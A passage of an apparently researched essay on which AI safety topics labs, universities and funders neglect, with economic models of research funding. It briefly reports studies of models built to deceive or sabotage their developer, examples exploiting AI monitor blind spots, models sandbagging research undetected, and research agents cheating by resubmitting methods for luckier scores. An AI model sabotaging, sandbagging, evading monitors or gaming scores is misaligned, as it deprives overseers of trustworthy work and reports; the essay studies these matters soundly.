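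The three neglected topics are expected to stay neglected for different reasons. A company that builds a deceptive "model organism", a model deliberately made to deceive so that researchers can study it, may alarm the public, encourage regulation and make it easier for a court to find that the company knew about a danger. When several companies' agents cause an accident together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has little reason to prevent such accidents. Safety by design takes years and might mean giving up deep learning, which has no well-developed replacement.

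A popular topic can still need outside research. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to write safety tests that are easy to pass. An independent team that repeats a company's evaluation may therefore find problems the company preferred not to look for.

Other researchers disputed the count when Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the paper on the forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, listed three of the company's interpretability papers that the search had missed. He also objected that the human-feedback category included almost any paper about aligning a model after pretraining. A co-author replied that neither search method had found the missing papers and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. Including them would raise interpretability's share only from 24 to 27 percent. Stein-Perlman's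 own complaint, that a count of papers doesn't measure their quality, is harder to answer.

Unpublished work could matter more than either objection. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may hold back safety research that gives them a commercial advantage or would help attackers, and they suspect that a lot of robustness work goes unpublished for these reasons. Outsiders may therefore see the smallest share of the work on topics that labs have the strongest commercial reasons to study.

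### What happened to the forecasts

The forecast for model organisms was inaccurate for Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, since Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists about 60 pieces of research from October 2024 to July 2026, and at least seven use deliberately flawed models. One of these, AuditBench, provides 56 models with hidden behaviours for comparing methods of finding those behaviours. Anthropic has also trained models to sabotage the company and checked whether its own pre-release audits would catch them. Model organisms may have become attractive because a lab that audits its models before release needs a way to test the audit.

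Multi-agent safety has remained a small topic on the blog. The clearest example of such work is an April 2026 study, which found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This part of the topic is closest to the labs' own products, since agents now often work in teams. The study does not cover accidents between different companies' agents, where blame is hardest to assign.

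The forecast for safety by design also held at Anthropic. In July 2026, the company described a way to confine a language model's dangerous knowledge to modules that developers can switch off. The method resembles unlearning more than safety by design, because the system is still a large pretrained model.

Research on control has grown, as Delaney and colleagues predicted. They had found no papers on it from the three companies and few incentives to pursue it. But they knew of one study explicitly about control, by outside researchers, and expected labs to follow if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. Anthropic has since published tools for testing control methods and a set of examples that exploit blind spots in AI monitors. It has also published several studies on honesty and on removing dangerous knowledge, two other topics that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow.

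Anthropic is a poor test of how companies in general respond to incentives, because Delaney and colleagues had already singled it out as an exception. A fairer test would repeat the original search on all three labs' papers published since July 2024.

### How the labs' agendas differ

The labs seem to divide some of the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes keeping models' written reasoning informative enough to monitor as a core research goal, and the company also wants auditing methods that go beyond this. Anthropic studies the same problem but has also put much effort into interpreting models' internals. It has trained some models to answer questions about their own internal activity and others to report behaviour they learned during fine-tuning. Such methods might still work if models stopped writing down their real reasons.

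In 2024, Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents. Delaney and colleagues excluded this work because it did not meet their search criteria, so their count of zero for multi-agent safety understates what the company was doing. DeepMind had also run an unlearning competition that attracted more than a thousand teams.

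The labs sometimes share tools and results. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published their findings. Anthropic has also released Petri, a program in which AI agents test other models in simulated situations. Free tools like Petri save other labs from repeating the engineering, but labs that rely on Petri will also miss the problems it fails to detect.

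### Everyday harms

Delaney and colleagues count only research on large-scale risks from systems still in development. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, use a broader definition that includes harms from products already in use. They collected generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and used a language model to classify 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release.

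They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. Papers with these words made up 4 percent of the companies' output and 6 percent of the universities'. In this table, a paper by authors from several institutions counts as a fraction of a paper for each.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
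| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies came closest to matching the universities on accuracy, which customers notice at once. They lagged furthest on misinformation, where much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. The theory predicts this pattern, but some of the counts are very small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Companies also have data about how people use their products, so they may study these harms privately. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publish their findings, because these could be used against them in court.

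Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that emphasises rare but catastrophic risks. Their counts can't separate the two, since a company might test a model before release because it fears a catastrophe or because it doesn't want an embarrassing launch.

### The field as a whole

Universities could fill the gaps that companies leave. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, provide the largest count of the whole field's publications. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 about safety. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent.

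The mix of topics in safety research changed greatly between 2020 and 2025. Agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and goals mathematically, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers to 0.6 percent. The number of papers on it rose slightly, from six to about eight, but the field as a whole grew enormously from only 34 papers in 2020. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers, even as it grew from 19 papers to more than 400.

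Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 percent of papers, or from about six papers to about 770. Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. However, all 398 papers in their capability-control group are about alignment training, which includes the methods that make chatbots more useful. Part of the shift is therefore growth in alignment training, the topic the labs favour most.

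The next table compares these results with those of Delaney and colleagues. The categories match only roughly, and some of the labs' papers appeared at the conferences.

| Topic | Three labs, 2022 to mid-2024 | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Safety by design (conferences: agent foundations only) | 3% | 2% |
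| Model organisms | 1% | 0.1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 1% |
| Control | 0% | 0.1% |

The wider field put relatively more effort than the labs into interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but it neglected the same topics. Commercial incentives can't fully explain this, because academics have no product to sell. They do need results that reviewers will accept, and 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, while only about 1 percent studied people.

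Conference papers also give a poor picture of what the labs do. Silva and Oduro found just three papers from six years that were mainly about model organisms, fewer than half as many as Anthropic listed on its blog in under two years. Their count excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It also uses a narrow definition of safety that leaves out most papers on the reliability of ordinary models. The two language models they compared agreed only moderately, after allowing for chance, on whether safety was an important enough aim for a paper to count.

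Silva and Oduro are concerned with racism. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its title or abstract, and only eight mention race at all. This is partly because their definitions generally assign social bias to ethics rather than safety. But even when they looked at papers in any category, only three of the 254 about race described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others had found that alignment training and filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Researchers who read only safety papers would probably miss these side effects of safety methods.

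The list of neglected topics therefore depends partly on which harms one worries about. Delaney and colleagues point to long-term research on catastrophic risks, Strauss and colleagues to harms from products in use, and Silva and Oduro to harms to particular groups. Silva and Oduro also found only 28 conference papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks combined, even though catastrophe has received more attention in public debate.

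### If alignment strategies converge

Sutskever told Patel that he expects "a convergence of strategies" among the labs, mainly in alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the right goals. He thinks that as AI becomes visibly more powerful, companies will become much more "paranoid" and fierce competitors will work together on safety. He called the work between OpenAI and Anthropic a small first step. He expects that every company will eventually want its first superintelligent system to care about people, democracy or sentient life in general.

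That is agreement about a goal, which companies could pursue with very different methods. The goal is also disputed. Patel objected that most sentient beings may one day be AI systems, so an AI that cared about all of them might not leave humans in control. Sutskever conceded that caring about all sentient beings might not be the best criterion but said companies should have it on a short list of ideas.

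The labs had not converged on their models' values by October 2025. Anthropic gave models from four companies more than 300,000 questions that forced a choice between values, and each model prioritized those values differently. The researchers also found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the documents that describe how models should behave. Two companies could therefore write similar principles and still train models that act differently.

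If the labs do converge, they may have learned what works, or they may all have overlooked the same problem. Falling scores soon expose a bad capability method, but a bad alignment method may look fine until models become much more capable. Suppose a method has a 50 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and five labs adopt it after it passes their tests. If each lab runs an independent test that would catch the flaw half the time, the chance that the method is flawed falls to 3 percent. If all five rely on one such test, the chance falls only to 33 percent. If tests on today's models would catch the flaw only 10 percent of the time, the chance is 37 percent after five independent tests and 47 percent after one shared test, so even careful, independent labs would have little reason for confidence.

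Agreement among labs would be stronger evidence if they had reached it with different tests and had published the methods that failed. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI helps because each lab tested models it had not built. Agreement that came from shared staff and software would be weaker evidence. Jan Leike, for instance, co-led OpenAI's alignment team before moving to Anthropic to continue similar work. Labs whose models tend to make the same mistakes have particular reason to want testers who think differently.

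Sutskever also worries about labs converging on a bad idea. He told Patel that everyone has been "locked into" building AI that improves itself, and blamed the shortage of ideas. Labs could likewise settle on an alignment strategy because it was the only well-developed one available when they needed it.

### Safety research by AI systems

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, the job of reducing ten problems in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried. On each of three to five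 tests, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined these fractions by taking their geometric mean. A method that achieved 80 percent of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while one that achieved 40 percent on all three would score 40. This stopped the agents from succeeding by improving on a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

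The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long would have cost about $130, excluding the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

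The contest was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea. The variety of their methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly as scores rose, and agents that explored more widely did not do better. Agents were also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

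Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these problems with harder tasks, such as overseeing a system that understands more than its overseers do. On those tasks, people may not notice an automated researcher's mistakes.

AI systems seem much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human. Almost all the other models were statistically close to guessing. If the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair were worth $10 million and the other nothing, a lab would average $5 million per pair by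 tossing a coin, $6 million by using the model and $7.7 million by using a human expert.

Human judgement is an unreliable standard here. The researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussing their choices. Agreement rose to 77 percent after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and kept only pairs with confident ratings and a clear gap in scores. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points because there are so few pairs.

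*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that unusual AI research proposals are more often weak than good ideas that people have missed, so AI systems may offer little help with neglected topics. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research up to 2025, with what scientists in four fields published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and general methods as the scientists but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals that resembled no human paper. However, the fields were not specifically about safety, and reviewers can undervalue strange ideas.

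### Toward what can be measured

Cheap automated research could draw effort towards problems that already have good tests. Suppose a lab has ten researchers working on failures it can measure and ten on failures it can't. If AI agents take over the measurable work, all twenty researchers could work on the failures the lab can't measure. But if managers compare results per dollar, the measurable work will look so productive that it attracts still more money, along with people to supervise the agents. Most published safety research already relied on automated measurements before agents could do the research.

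Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine the results. A neglected topic could then benefit as soon as somebody built good tests for it. One test would not be enough, because methods that agents developed against a single test did not generalise. For multi-agent safety, researchers might simulate many kinds of accident between different companies' agents. This approach would be harder to apply to safety by design, because a test on today's models can't show whether a completely different kind of AI would be safer.

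Automated research could also fail unnoticed on tasks that are hard to check. Anthropic found in 2025 that models could deliberately do poor research without simple AI monitors detecting it, and in 2026 it published a method for testing defences against this. A lab that relied on such models might see little progress on a difficult safety problem and move its compute to one where scores were still rising.

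## Public and philanthropic money for neglected research

Governments and charities can pay for research that labs neglect because it earns them too little. They can draw fairly specific advice on how to do this from economic models of competing firms. These models also suggest that familiar policies such as patents, prizes and general research subsidies may not improve the choice of projects.

### What the models suggest paying for

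A funder can pay labs to pursue less similar approaches. In the earlier example of two firms whose results are worth $4 billion or $10 billion, a firm that moves to an independent path gains $750 million and society gains $1.5 billion. If the path costs an extra $1 billion, a payment of a little over $250 million would persuade the firm to take it, and society would still have a net gain of $500 million. The payment must depend on the path being different from the rival's, because giving both firms $250 million for research of any kind would give neither a reason to move.

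It is also worth paying firms to reveal their failures, and in Akcigit and Liu's model fairly small payments are enough. A grant-maker could get the same result by requiring every grantee to publish failed experiments. AI labs may face legal as well as commercial obstacles to sharing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs could avoid redundant work by exchanging alignment methods and ways of testing models, but that fear of antitrust action may deter them. New legislation or official guidance could remove that fear without any grants.

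Some research earns a lab nothing. In the earlier example of accidents between different companies' agents, a lab that switched from a popular topic to this one would be $7 million worse off, while society would gain $100 million in safety. A grant of just over $7 million would persuade the lab to switch.

### How more money can add to crowding

A tax credit for all AI research would be easier to run, but the extra research could go to problems where it adds less value. In the earlier four-lab example, problem A is worth 100, problem B is worth 60, and three of the four labs work on A. If a subsidy brings in a fifth lab, it will also choose A, because its expected prize is 23.4 there and 22.5 on B. But it would add only 6.25 to the expected total value on A, compared with 15 on B. Raising both prizes by half wouldn't change the labs' choices, which depend on the ratio between the prizes.

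Bryan and Lemus conclude that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. In the four-lab example, a funder could keep two labs on B by paying each of them about 6.7. To calculate that amount, the funder has to know what B is worth, perhaps before anyone has tried to solve it. A patent office doesn't have to make this judgement because it considers only the inventions that people bring to it. Patents and prizes can therefore produce the right amount of research in the wrong areas.

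A prize for a specific, neglected problem avoids this difficulty if whoever chose the problem judged its value well. A prize for an already famous problem will mostly attract more people to a crowded field.

### How far from existing work to go

Research can also be too different from what came before. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) represents questions as points on a line, where neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Each discovery improves guesses about the questions around it. Proteins work somewhat like this, because those with similar chemical sequences tend to have similar shapes. Biologists have determined more than 150,000 shapes by experiment, and each one helps predict others.

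A discovery brings the greatest immediate benefit when it is a moderate distance from existing knowledge. A very close one adds little because people could already guess the answer, while a very distant one leaves a wide gap in which guesses are still poor.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the variance of a guess rises by 1 for every unit of distance beyond the last known answer. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the variance at a distance x from one of them is

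x(X − x)/X.

Suppose also that a guess is worth 1 minus its variance, or nothing if the variance is above 1. The table shows what a first discovery is worth at three distances, and what the best second discovery would then add.

| Distance of the first discovery | Value of the first discovery | Value of the best second discovery | Variance of the guess about the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
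| 1 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.85 | 1.5 |

A first discovery at a distance of 6 from existing knowledge is immediately worth less than one at a distance of 3, but the total value of two discoveries is 3.0 either way. After the distant discovery, the best second question lies halfway between that discovery and existing knowledge. People can already make a better guess at its answer, so the next researcher has an easier search and more reason to make the effort. The drawback is that the distant question is harder to answer.

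Carnehl and Schneider call such distant projects "moonshots" and find that they can benefit society if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. If research were very cheap, later researchers would probably succeed without a moonshot, and if it were very expensive, few would try to fill the gap.

A funder who wants moonshots must promise to reward success, even if it covers all the researcher's costs. In the example, a researcher with no costs would still choose a distance of 3, because that discovery has the greatest immediate value. Most research grants only cover costs. But researchers in the model choose their own questions, while a real grant-maker can reject proposals that are too close to existing work, which partly substitutes for a reward.

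An AI system that needed no large-scale pretraining would be very different from most of what researchers work on now. A good result about such a system might be of little use to a company selling coding agents today, but it could show other researchers which intermediate designs were worth trying.

### What academic freedom buys

A funder that doesn't know which neglected ideas are good can let scientists choose what to work on. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares companies, which can tell scientists what to work on, with universities, which can't. Scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own projects.

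Suppose a scientist has a chance p of completing a stage of research worth V, and a chance q of preferring to work on something else. A university lets her switch, which loses it q × pV on average. A company can keep her on the research by paying her z extra when she would rather switch, which costs it q × z on average. It is therefore better for a company to do the research if pV is greater than z, and for a university to do it if pV is smaller.

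Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that must pass ten stages and would then be worth $10 billion. If the chance of passing the last nine is one in a thousand, success at the first stage is worth about $10 million. A company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000. Suppose either has a 1.5 percent chance of completing a stage in a year of work, and the academic spends a fifth of her time on something else.

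| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's full effort | $150,000 | $150 million |
| Academic's contribution after pay | +$20,000 | About +$120 million |
| Company scientist's contribution after pay | −$50,000 | About +$150 million |

The first stage is worth doing at a university, but no company would hire anyone for it. By the last stage, the difference in pay is trivial, and the effort lost at a university is worth a great deal.

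Academic freedom can also keep more lines of research going. Suppose an idea leads to two projects, an applied one that is two stages from a product and a basic one that is five stages away. At company wages, the basic project may not be worth its cost, so a company that owns the idea puts all its scientists on the applied one. If the idea is public, some academics will probably work on each project.

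This argument is weaker for AI research that needs a lot of computing power, because chips cost a university at least as much as they cost a lab. Saving $100,000 in pay hardly matters if the experiment costs $5 million. Academic freedom produces variety only if academics want to study different things, and Klinger and colleagues found that MIT and Stanford were among the organisations with the narrowest range of AI topics.

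### The main programmes

The UK's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the AI Security Institute, part of the UK government. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the grants in February 2026.

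The funded projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science, and include three that are not obvious products for an AI lab. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible, which would explain and predict but not pursue goals. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what the systems should remember. A Stanford team is working on a training algorithm with more predictable results.

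The AI Security Institute planned to invite more applications in the summer of 2026, but it now states in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year. It expects to run other academic grants. A single funding round can bring economists and mathematicians into a neglected field, but they may not stay if they can't expect another grant.

A second British programme departs further from the dominant recipe. *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million effort by the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop software tools that AI agents can use to prove mathematically that a program or control system does what it should. The programme's theory grants, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, include work on the logic of probability and on category theory, a branch of abstract algebra.

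The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which helped to pioneer research on AI control. Through Project Tailwind, it is looking for people to found new safety organisations.

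Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, works on a smaller scale. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, records 27 grants by the foundation, worth about $10 million, in 2025 and estimates $20 million for 2026. The labs and several philanthropists also pay into an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. One of its grants supports a University of Toronto study of how groups of AI agents punish bad behaviour, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

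The National Science Foundation is the main public funder of basic computing research in the United States. Carnehl and Schneider note that it mostly lets academics choose their own projects. It also leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which since January 2024 has given academics access to computing power, some of it donated by companies. The pilot helps with the cost of chips but does not steer researchers towards neglected topics.

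### How the money compares

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, or about $107 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would take, at that rate, to spend as much as each programme. Pounds are converted at $1.35.

| Programme | Money | Anthropic spends as much in |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | 9 days |
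| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million, mid-2024 to 2027 | 18 hours |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in its first round | 8 hours |
| Schmidt Sciences (AI safety) | About $20 million expected in 2026 | 4.5 hours |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | 2 hours |

These comparisons make the programmes look less important than they are. Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving customers, and a funder of neglected research doesn't have to match what labs spend on popular topics. If Anthropic gave 5 percent of its compute to safety research, the starting share in Gan's model, that would come to about $2 billion a year. The nine funders with a clear 2026 estimate in the bulletin expect to give about $1.8 billion in total, though some of that is counted twice. Philanthropists may already spend about as much on safety as a leading lab does, but nobody outside the labs knows what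 share of compute they actually give to it.

The money reaches some of the topics the labs neglect. Delaney and colleagues found little work by the labs on safety by design, which is the purpose of LawZero's project and was the original purpose of ARIA's programme. Accidents between different companies' agents get less attention, though the Toronto study is relevant to them. The bulletin also lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among the interests of the Swiss foundation Macroscopic, which plans to give $100 million in 2026.

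Harms from products already in use seem to attract less of this money than possible catastrophes. One exception is the OpenAI Foundation, which includes effects on young people among its concerns. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes another, a set of 20 British projects on the risks of AI in areas such as finance and health care.

### Whether funders follow one another

Funders of AI safety research often know the same people. Geoffrey Irving, who will lead Resolution, was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project, according to DIGIT. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Yoshua Bengio both advise the Alignment Project, according to the fund's website. That doesn't mean Bengio had any part in the decision to fund LawZero. The fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority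 research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood.

The money is also concentrated. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of it in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. If its staff misjudge a topic, few other funders can make up the difference.

The number of people who decide separately matters more than the number of people consulted. Suppose a fifth of experts think an unusual idea deserves money. A panel of five that votes by majority will fund it 6 percent of the time, but if five funders each ask one expert, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will fund it. Separate funders would also fund more bad ideas, and the arrangement works only if the experts judge independently. But the experts in the *TASTE* study often disagreed at first about which proposal was better,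 so a single panel's ranking doesn't deserve much trust.

Some current practices help. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. On the platform Manifund, individual grantmakers decide separately. Manifund made 234 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025, according to the bulletin, while Coefficient Giving made 226 totaling about $400 million. The Alignment Project's backers may each score applications by their own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

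Under the same guidance, proposals should be original and go beyond "incremental improvements". But they should also show a track record and attention to what industry or regulators need, and both criteria could favour conventional proposals.

### Work the labs would have done anyway

A grant achieves little if a lab would soon have done the same work. Suppose a popular project is worth $40 million to society but has a 90 percent chance of being done without the grant, while a neglected one is worth $15 million and has a 10 percent chance. Funding the popular project adds $4 million in value on average, and funding the neglected one adds $13.5 million.

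ARIA cancelled part of its programme for this reason. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the programme's tools would need. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities needed would "come online soon by default". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, reports that the money went to the mathematical tools instead.

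However, the revised programme has moved closer to what companies want. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where customers already pay for better products. Dalrymple also expects the labs to use the free tools to train their models, since a program that checks proofs is a good grader for reinforcement learning. The tools could therefore make software safer but also strengthen the dominant approach.

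Money from the labs doesn't have to replace their own research. In the earlier example of a $10 million method for detecting hidden goals, the five labs could each put $2 million into a common fund and receive a benefit worth $12 million, instead of waiting for one another to pay. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund can work this way, but a lab that contributes to them may influence which of its weaknesses outsiders study.

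### What outsiders can test

Academics have much less computing power than the labs and usually can't inspect the internals of the best models. Funders can address part of this problem by giving academics more computing power. At its launch, the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger compute budgets. Some neglected work also needs few chips. Economists can study incentives without any chips, and Chen and colleagues' automated researchers needed only one chip for each training run.

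Grants of this size cannot pay for a full-scale test of an alternative to the transformer. The Alignment Project's grants go up to £1 million, while Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute over the coming years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Public money can fund early experiments that persuade a lab or an investor to pay for a larger test. The results will sometimes be misleading, as those of MiniMax's small trials of linear attention were.

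Access to closed models is hard to buy. Researchers who want to know whether such a model hides its goals need its owner's permission, and a lab could refuse those whose findings are most likely to embarrass it. A charity can only ask for access, but a government can make it a condition of its contracts or require it by law.

### Ideas that deserve neglect

Many unpopular ideas are unpopular because they are bad. The Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten applicants, and a funder that selected only for unusual ideas would encourage applicants to propose them regardless of merit. Carnehl and Schneider's model does not support such a policy either, since a discovery too far from existing knowledge is of little use.

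A funder can limit the cost of bad ideas by starting small. Suppose an idea has a 5 percent chance of being worth $50 million, and a full project costs $3 million. The idea's expected value is $2.5 million, so it isn't worth funding outright. If a $300,000 pilot can show whether the idea is good, the expected cost falls to $450,000, because only one idea in twenty goes on to the full project. The funder then gains about $2 million per idea on average. Real pilots are less reliable, but even a rough one can make an unlikely idea worth trying.

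For its cancelled machine learning project, ARIA planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals before choosing one, so it could stop before spending most of the money.

### Shared lists of priorities

Funders could avoid repeating one another's work by agreeing on what research is needed. The most ambitious attempt to reach such agreement is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It followed a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Its organisers combined earlier lists of research proposals, sent the draft to all participants, and revised it to show where most of them agreed. They hope it will inform research funding.

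The list covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, mental health and the loss of control over AI. Labs have neglected several of its topics, such as testing groups of agents together. Bengio and colleagues also identify "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about air safety. In AI, these areas include ways of assessing risks and verifying that a system meets its specification.

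Funders can see from a list of research priorities which problems matter but not who is already working on them, so the list does little to prevent duplication. Suppose five funders each choose one of ten listed topics at random. On average, they will cover about 4.1 different topics. If they all choose at random from the three that seem most urgent, they will cover only about 2.6. If they divide the list among them, they will cover five. A public register of current and failed projects would therefore reduce duplication more than another list would.

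The list's effect on correlation depends on how specific its entries are. Some entries in the Consensus are problems that researchers can approach in many ways, such as detecting whether a model knows it is being tested. Others are methods, such as filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data. If every lab adopts the same method and it has a hidden flaw, all their models will have the same weakness. The Consensus is also unlikely to include an idea that only a few researchers believe in, because its organisers looked for broad agreement.

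On child safety, Bengio and colleagues think the science is fairly mature and companies mainly need to adopt common standards. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, a government would probably achieve more by making companies apply existing research than by funding more.
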